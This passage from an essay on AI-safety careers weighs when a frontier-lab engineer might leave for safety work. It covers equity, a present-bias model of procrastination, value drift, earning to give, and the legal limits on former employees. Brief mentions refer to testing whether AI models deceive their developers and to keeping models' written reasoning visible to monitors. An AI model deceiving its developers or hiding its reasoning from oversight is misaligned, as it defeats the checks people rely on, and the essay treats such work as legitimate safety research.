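Benson runs a business that trades in such shares but had not surveyed anyone, so this is an informed impression. It fits SignalFire's data, reported by TechRepublic, showing high two-year retention at Anthropic. An earlier offer also rewarded long service. In 2025 Anthropic bought back up to 20 per cent of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.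 The company was worth $61.5 billion then and about $1.5 trillion at the listing price. Anyone who left in 2025 with half a grant unvested gave up far more than she could have expected, and her former colleagues will remember that when they think about leaving.

Nobody seems to have published a count of departures since the listing, and TRT Haber reports that the number of employees who sold shares on the first day is unknown. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, but he is only one person. There should be better evidence after the first quarterly results, when staff can sell many more shares. If the listing is helping people leave, departures should rise most among those who joined by 2024. Someone would still have to find out how many of those who left went into safety work and how many retired or founded start-ups.

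The share price may also affect when people leave. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. An employee might wait for the price to recover and, if it does, keep waiting to see how much further it can rise. Setting a leaving date that doesn't depend on the price would keep her from delaying for either reason.

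### Leaving next year, every year

Even with enough savings, the engineer would have to search for a job, interview, and tell a team that relies on her that she is leaving. The effort and discomfort are immediate, while the benefits of her safety work come later. *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, models how people put off such tasks while sincerely intending to do them. The person in the model has a *present bias*, meaning she gives extra weight to whatever happens today over anything later.

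Suppose that leaving costs her 10 on the day she does it, that each year's delay loses 6 in later benefits, and that she gives everything after today half its full weight. She compares leaving now with leaving next year:

- She pays the cost of 10 today, which counts as −10.
- She avoids paying the same 10 next year, which counts as +5.
- She avoids losing 6 through delay, which counts as +3.

The total is −2, so she waits. When next year becomes the present, she faces the same sum and waits again. If she gave the future its full weight, the total would be −10 + 10 + 6 = +6, and she would leave at once.

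She would also leave if she had to choose between now and never. If leaving is worth 60 in later benefits, those count as 30, and the score is +20, so she does not doubt that leaving is worthwhile. She stays because she thinks she is choosing between leaving this year and leaving next year, and she expects to be more decisive next year.

The plan can eventually stop being worth carrying out. Suppose the benefit of 60 comes from ten years worth 6 each, so that each year of waiting reduces it by 6.

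| Years she has already waited | Benefits still to come | Score for leaving now instead of next year | Score for leaving now instead of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −2 | +20 |
| 3 | 42 | −2 | +11 |
| 6 | 24 | −2 | +2 |
| 7 | 18 | −2 | −1 |

After seven years, leaving now looks worse to the engineer than never leaving, so she drops the plan. Someone who gave the future its full weight would still leave then, for a gain of 8. The engineer would probably tell herself that it was too late, and she might not notice that she had never decided to stay.

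O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people do better if they know about their own bias. Suppose an engineer realises that if she doesn't leave now, she will wait at least two years. Leaving now instead of in two years scores −10 + 5 + 6 = +1, so she leaves. She needs only a realistic forecast of what she will do next year, not more willpower. An engineer who has already missed one leaving date has good evidence for that forecast.

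A weight of one half is a strong bias, and with these numbers anyone who gives the future a weight above 0.625 would leave. But the engineer can resign on any working day, and delaying by one day loses only about 0.016. Even if she gave the future a weight of 0.99, leaving today instead of tomorrow would score about −0.08, so she would wait. A very slight bias can therefore cause a long delay if she reconsiders every morning.

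This is a good argument for a fixed date, provided that missing it carries a penalty. In the yearly example, any immediate penalty above 2 would make her leave, even though leaving itself is a loss of 10. She could promise a friend outside the company that on 1 October 2029 she will either show him her resignation letter or explain why she hasn't written one. The research on if-then plans gives some support for naming a specific date and action.

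She should arrange her departure well in advance. A year beforehand, the burden of leaving and the loss from further delay are both in the future, so she halves both. Leaving in one year instead of two then scores −5 + 5 + 3 = +3, and she will gladly commit to it. The most binding arrangement would be to accept a safety job that starts several months later. She could also make leaving less burdensome, since with these numbers she would leave at once if the burden were below 6. Applying for jobs and meeting possible colleagues while still employed would spread out much of the effort.

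Waiting for an ideal job can make the problem worse. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2001), O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a person may pass up a good option because she intends to take a better one that she never gets round to. The engineer might turn down a decent post at a safety nonprofit because she plans to found her own organisation, and then never found it. She could guard against this by naming the least attractive safety job she would accept on her leaving date.

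Nobody appears to have measured present bias in AI researchers considering a move. Present bias also doesn't explain every decision to stay. The loss of unvested shares falls mostly in the future, so someone who stays to collect them may be weighing the future properly and simply want the money. Savings might persuade her to leave, but a penalty or a promise to a friend would not.

### Promotion, colleagues and fatalism

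After several years in the job, the engineer could also stop wanting to leave. Expert 1 in 80,000 Hours' survey warns of the inertia of a comfortable capabilities role in which a person is always getting promoted and "never quite getting around to working on the most core safety stuff". Each promotion would probably bring her more shares, a larger project and junior colleagues who depend on her.

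It would also give her a better argument for staying, since Expert 4 accepts lobbying for safety as a reason to hold a very senior capabilities role. She can test that argument by trying to name decisions about safety that she changed in the past year. If she can, her influence may be worth keeping. If she can't, she is relying on influence she expects to have after the next promotion.

Her colleagues' views would probably affect hers. Expert 1 has found that people at companies developing capabilities tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and guesses that motivated reasoning and conformity explain much of this. Some of them may have thought so before they joined. 80,000 Hours notes that most employees will be honest when they praise the company's work, but that companies select people who believe in their decisions. The engineer would hear the same opinion from many intelligent people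 and could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Nolan spoke to three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company, and reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting safety at the centre. Weinberg reports that the company has sought more people with ordinary technology backgrounds and business ambitions. Someone who joins in late 2026 may therefore find fewer colleagues who share her worries about safety than she would have in 2023.

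Owning company shares could add to the pressure. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that employees' stakes could influence how they approach safety, because the share price will react when a cautious decision hurts profits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure. But he has also reportedly worried that such large rewards could make it harder to keep people who care about the mission. According to Fore, the company has been asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Candidates have a reason to give a nobler answer while they are trying to get hired, so it could be useful for the engineer to ask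 herself the same question every year once she has the job.

Fatalism, which Coxon found among most of the colleagues he consulted, works differently because it could remove an engineer's reason to leave even as she becomes more worried about AI. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that he was scared himself but found it very hard to imagine AI development stopping or pausing. He may be right, but safety researchers may still improve the systems that get built. An engineer who believes that her resignation won't slow anything down has reason to doubt that resigning would prevent harm, but not that she could do useful work elsewhere.

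Employees who worry about AI development don't contradict themselves just by staying. Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's models, signed the July letter on pacing AI development and wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society. Someone can sincerely want a rule that binds every company and also think that quitting on their own would achieve little. It is harder to defend the engineer's staying on these grounds, because she took the job on the understanding that she would leave it.

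### Value drift or learning?

*Value drift* is a change in a person's aims or beliefs that she would not have endorsed beforehand. In Expert 4's hypothetical example, someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends among AI researchers and comes to appreciate what the systems can do. Eventually she accepts some reason to think that people exaggerate the risk, although she never heard an argument that would have convinced her when she started. Expert 4 would not be surprised to hear such a story, but doesn't claim to know how common it is.

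80,000 Hours thinks a person's views are unlikely to reverse completely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but it accepts that colleagues might change her mind with good arguments. The engineer would see unpublished results and learn how models fail in practice, and she might discover that one of her fears rested on a misunderstanding. If she still left because of the opinions she held at 24, she would be ignoring the knowledge she had joined to gain.

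A researcher in a capabilities job may struggle to tell drift from learning while it is happening, because both feel like understanding the subject better. Before she starts, she could write down which findings would make her more or less worried. For example, she might write that she would worry less if monitors reliably caught models that were trying to deceive their developers. If she later worries less because she has seen strong results of that kind, she has probably learned something, but if she has seen no such results and mainly remembers enjoying the company of colleagues who weren't worried, she has probably drifted.

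Bengio's account of himself suggests that an employee's new belief deserves more scrutiny if it justifies staying for next year's shares than if it would cost her money. The belief may still be true, and some of the evidence for it may be confidential, so nobody outside the company can check it for her.

Friends outside the company can still help, which is why Expert 4 makes having them a condition of taking the job. 80,000 Hours advises employees to talk to some people whose income doesn't depend on the company's success, and suggests that an engineer might spend some working time with a safety research group.

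Friends outside the company can also put pressure on her. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If most of her friends think so, the engineer might hide her doubts about the danger, or stop seeing them because every dinner turns into an argument about her job. She would do better to have at least one friend who worries about AI but could accept a good argument for staying. That is the friend she should explain her decision to on the leaving date.

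All of this relies on opinion and personal experience. Nobody seems to have surveyed frontier company staff about their beliefs before they joined and again years later, or compared them with people who turned down the same offers. Without such data, we can't say whether working at these companies makes people less worried, whether less worried people choose to work there, or how much of any change comes from better information.

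### Staying in order to give

The engineer might also decide to stay because she thinks donating her money would do more for safety than working on it herself, which people in effective altruism call *earning to give*. Only the pay she has yet to earn can justify staying on these grounds, since she could leave tomorrow and still donate all her vested shares.

Suppose $1 million of her shares vest each year, and a safety organisation can hire someone as useful as she was at the start for $500,000 a year, including overheads. The earlier guesses were 2 for her productivity after three years and 0.25 for the harm, so her donations would have to pay for 2.25 such people, costing $1.125 million a year, to do as much good as leaving.

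Anthropic would contribute some of this. According to Mint, employees it hired after 17 May 2024 can pledge up to a quarter of their vested shares, and the company will match the pledge one to one. If she pledged $250,000 and Anthropic matched it, she would still need to give another $625,000, leaving her with one-eighth of her shares and her salary to live on. With the higher estimate of harm from earlier, 0.67, even all of her shares plus the match would fall slightly short.

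The case is much stronger for some early employees. Those who joined before that date can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar they give. Suppose one of them would earn another $20 million by staying two more years. If she stayed and pledged half, she could direct $40 million to safety work, enough to employ 80 people for a year. Even if the organisations could spend only a tenth of that well, the donation would probably do more good than two years of her own research.

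The case for staying to donate depends largely on whether safety organisations can turn money into good work. METR, which has far more projects than staff, probably could. But many organisations lack experienced researchers, and money can't immediately produce them. An engineer with that experience may be harder to replace than her donation. Short AI timelines weaken the case further, because money from shares that vest in 2028 would arrive too late for work needed in 2027.

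Promises to give are easy to postpone for the same reasons as promises to leave. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their holdings, but Mother Jones' *The Anthropic IPO was a massive wealth transfer* (2026) quotes the company's filing, which calls such commitments "voluntary, revocable expressions". The engineer could make her own pledge harder to abandon by transferring shares to a charitable fund as they vest, because she could not take them back. She could also agree on a minimum yearly donation with the friend who is holding her to the leaving date. If she gives less than that, her reason for staying no longer applies, and she should leave.

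## What contracts and conflicts of interest leave usable

Suppose the engineer keeps to her leaving date and joins a safety nonprofit. Her old contract, the law and her new employer's rules will stop her from using some of what she gained. If a quarter of the gain assumed in the earlier model was knowledge she could no longer use, she would be 1.75 times as productive as at the start instead of twice. With eight years left, the break-even probability against starting in safety now would rise from 0.875 to 1. Against neutral work, it would rise only from 0.075 to 0.086.

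| Limit | Who imposes it | What it forbids | How long it lasts | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | The old employer | Sharing or using private company information | Often as long as the information stays private | Inside knowledge, contacts |
| Trade secret law | Courts, if the company sues | Using or revealing valuable secrets | As long as they stay secret | Inside knowledge |
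| Non-compete clause | The old employer | Joining a rival | Six to 12 months in the reported cases | Working time, choice of safety jobs |
| Non-disparagement clause | The old employer | Criticising the company | For life, under OpenAI's old terms | Credibility as an insider |
| Conflict-of-interest rule | The new employer | Work that could affect her own finances | Usually until she sells her shares | Savings held as shares |

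### General skill and protected methods

In the United States, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know it. The engineer couldn't take code with her, or rebuild an unpublished optimiser or a training run's exact data mix from memory. But courts generally let people use the skill and experience they gain at work, so she could still run a large training job and judge which experiment to try first.

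The boundary is less clear when she knows that something fails. If a colleague at the nonprofit proposes an experiment that her old team tried without success, the failure may itself be a trade secret, because knowing about it would save a competitor money. She might then have to let the colleague repeat the experiment without warning them.

A confidentiality agreement can cover much more than trade secrets. It might stop a former employee from telling outside testers which safety checks her team skipped, even if that information has no commercial value.

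A recent agreement shows what Anthropic guards most closely. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

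A pretraining engineer works closely with model architecture, so some of her most specialised knowledge would be information that Anthropic normally withholds even from invited evaluators. METR can now learn about much of the rest, including safeguards, through official channels. A former employee is therefore less valuable as a source of facts, though she could still help METR interpret what it finds.

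At METR she would also have new confidentiality duties. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tells staff not to base comments about AI companies on private information. METR's team inside Anthropic can't share its work even with colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

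### Non-compete clauses

In 2025, Nolan reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that kept some AI researchers from joining rival firms for six to 12 months. During that time they received their normal salaries but had no work to do. California generally refuses to enforce non-compete clauses against employees, so the risk is greater at DeepMind's London headquarters. English courts can enforce a clause that is no wider than the employer needs to protect its legitimate interests.

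A clause that only covers rival firms should not stop a move to UK AISI or to a nonprofit that evaluates models. Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, appears on METR's staff list, though that doesn't show whether he had such a clause or had to wait. LawZero could be a harder case because it is building AI itself. The engineer should check how the contract defines a competitor before she signs it.

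Such a clause would certainly affect a move from DeepMind to a safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI. If she had eight years left and was certain to switch, a six-month wait would lower the value of the work-first plan from 9.25 to 8.25, and a 12-month wait would lower it to 7.25, below the 8 for starting directly in safety. She would lose less if the contract let her do independent safety research while she waited.

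### What leavers may say about the company

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Agreeing protected those savings but reduced their credibility as insiders.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left that spring. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested shares he risked at nearly $2 million. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported at the time that he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements unless the agreement was mutual.

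That July, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. It said it was removing them from its standard terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

No frontier company seems to publish its full exit agreement, so their current terms are hard to compare. Coxon and Benton both publicly criticised Anthropic soon after leaving, which suggests that it no longer silences everyone who leaves, but two cases don't rule out stricter terms in private settlements. An applicant can ask to see the exit papers before she joins, when she has no shares to lose by refusing to sign.

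### When savings become a conflict of interest

A safety employer may hesitate to let the engineer assess a company whose success would make her richer. Anthropic's conditions for independent evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

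These rules would not stop her from taking a job. If she kept her Anthropic shares, she could do other research at Apollo, or perhaps evaluate OpenAI. But evaluating OpenAI creates a less obvious conflict, because a harsh report might raise the value of her shares in its rival.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain. It also refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. This weakens the case for staying in the capabilities role to donate, because METR couldn't accept the engineer's money while she worked at the company.

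Government rules are stricter. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, is part of a federal agency, so its staff must follow the general rules for federal officials. An official may not take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances. The usual exemption for listed shares has covered holdings of up to $15,000, but the engineer in the earlier example had earned shares worth $3.1 million. She would have to sell nearly all of them or stay out of work affecting the company. Officials must also normally stay out of specific cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. She might therefore be unable to test her old company's models even if she sold her shares on her first day.

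UK AISI is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants. They must declare any shares whose value they could influence through their position, and follow instructions to keep, manage or sell them. This gives the department more discretion than the American rule does.

Selling the shares would turn them into ordinary savings and remove most of the financial conflict. Limits on share sales could delay this, and shares in a private company can be harder to sell.

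Friendships can also create a conflict of interest, which the engineer can't remove by selling her equity. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the standards for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That standard is very strict for a small field where many people know one another. Still, the contacts that help the engineer get hired could make outsiders trust her assessments less.

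### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some contacts may also stop talking to her. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after investigating their contact with people outside the company.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how the dispute developed. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, which lets people check for signs of misbehaviour. In August, Balesni and several colleagues proposed that companies agree not to adopt designs that would hide this reasoning. He says he removed company secrets from the proposal and then, with OpenAI's permission to discuss it, sent it to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was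 OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation.

On 1 September, the news site The Information published claims about the design of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company fired all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

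The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI. The Indian Express (2026) reproduces Korbak's statement that OpenAI blamed his firing on the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI really fired them for their safety work.

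OpenAI replies that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that they had broken the policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks they mishandled.

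The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism, although a company might tolerate public complaints and still punish private contact with outsiders. Vanished messages can't show whether the researchers leaked anything. OpenAI could make its case easier to judge by accepting Balesni's invitation to give the three its specific concerns in writing.

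Both accounts lead to much the same advice for someone who has left a frontier company. If OpenAI is right, an employee can be fired for discussing sensitive work through an unapproved channel, and if the researchers are right, even contact that is part of the job can be dangerous. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and the engineer would become a third party once she left. She would risk little by sending a former colleague a question on Signal, but the colleague might be fired for answering.

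OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Former colleagues could still give the engineer references, discuss published papers with her and apply to work at her new organisation. Formal arrangements such as METR's would be a better source of private information, but they have limits too. METR said OpenAI redacted some of what METR could report from a pilot of embedded evaluators.

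### The right to warn

The law gives some protection to former employees who report a danger. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

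California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably exclude a pretraining engineer. It protects reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not social media posts or messages to a nonprofit.

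Tam notes in *United States* that Connecticut has adopted its own whistleblower protections. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees, as well as contractors, who report security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed its passage in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

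These protections would help the engineer tell an official that her old company was ignoring a danger, but they would not let her use the company's private methods to build a better monitor at a nonprofit. The best-known former employees have found ways to be useful without using company secrets. Kokotajlo and his colleagues base much of their forecasting on published measurements, and Coxon drew attention by describing the race and his colleagues' beliefs.

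### What survives departure

No study has measured how much of each kind of career capital people can use after leaving a frontier company. Based on the limits above, the most plausible order, from most to least, is:

1. **Engineering skill.** She could use nearly all of it from her first day, provided she doesn't reproduce protected methods. It may still go out of date.
2. **Savings.** She keeps what she has earned, but may have to sell her shares before she can work on certain companies.
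3. **Reputation.** Having worked at the company still helps her get a hearing, unless she has promised not to criticise it. Some people will doubt her independence.
4. **Contacts.** Former colleagues can recommend her and may later join her, but they can tell her much less about their work.
5. **Inside knowledge.** A general understanding of how companies build models survives, but she may be unable to share or use the details that would help outsiders most. She could go on using much more of it if she moved to a safety team at the same company.
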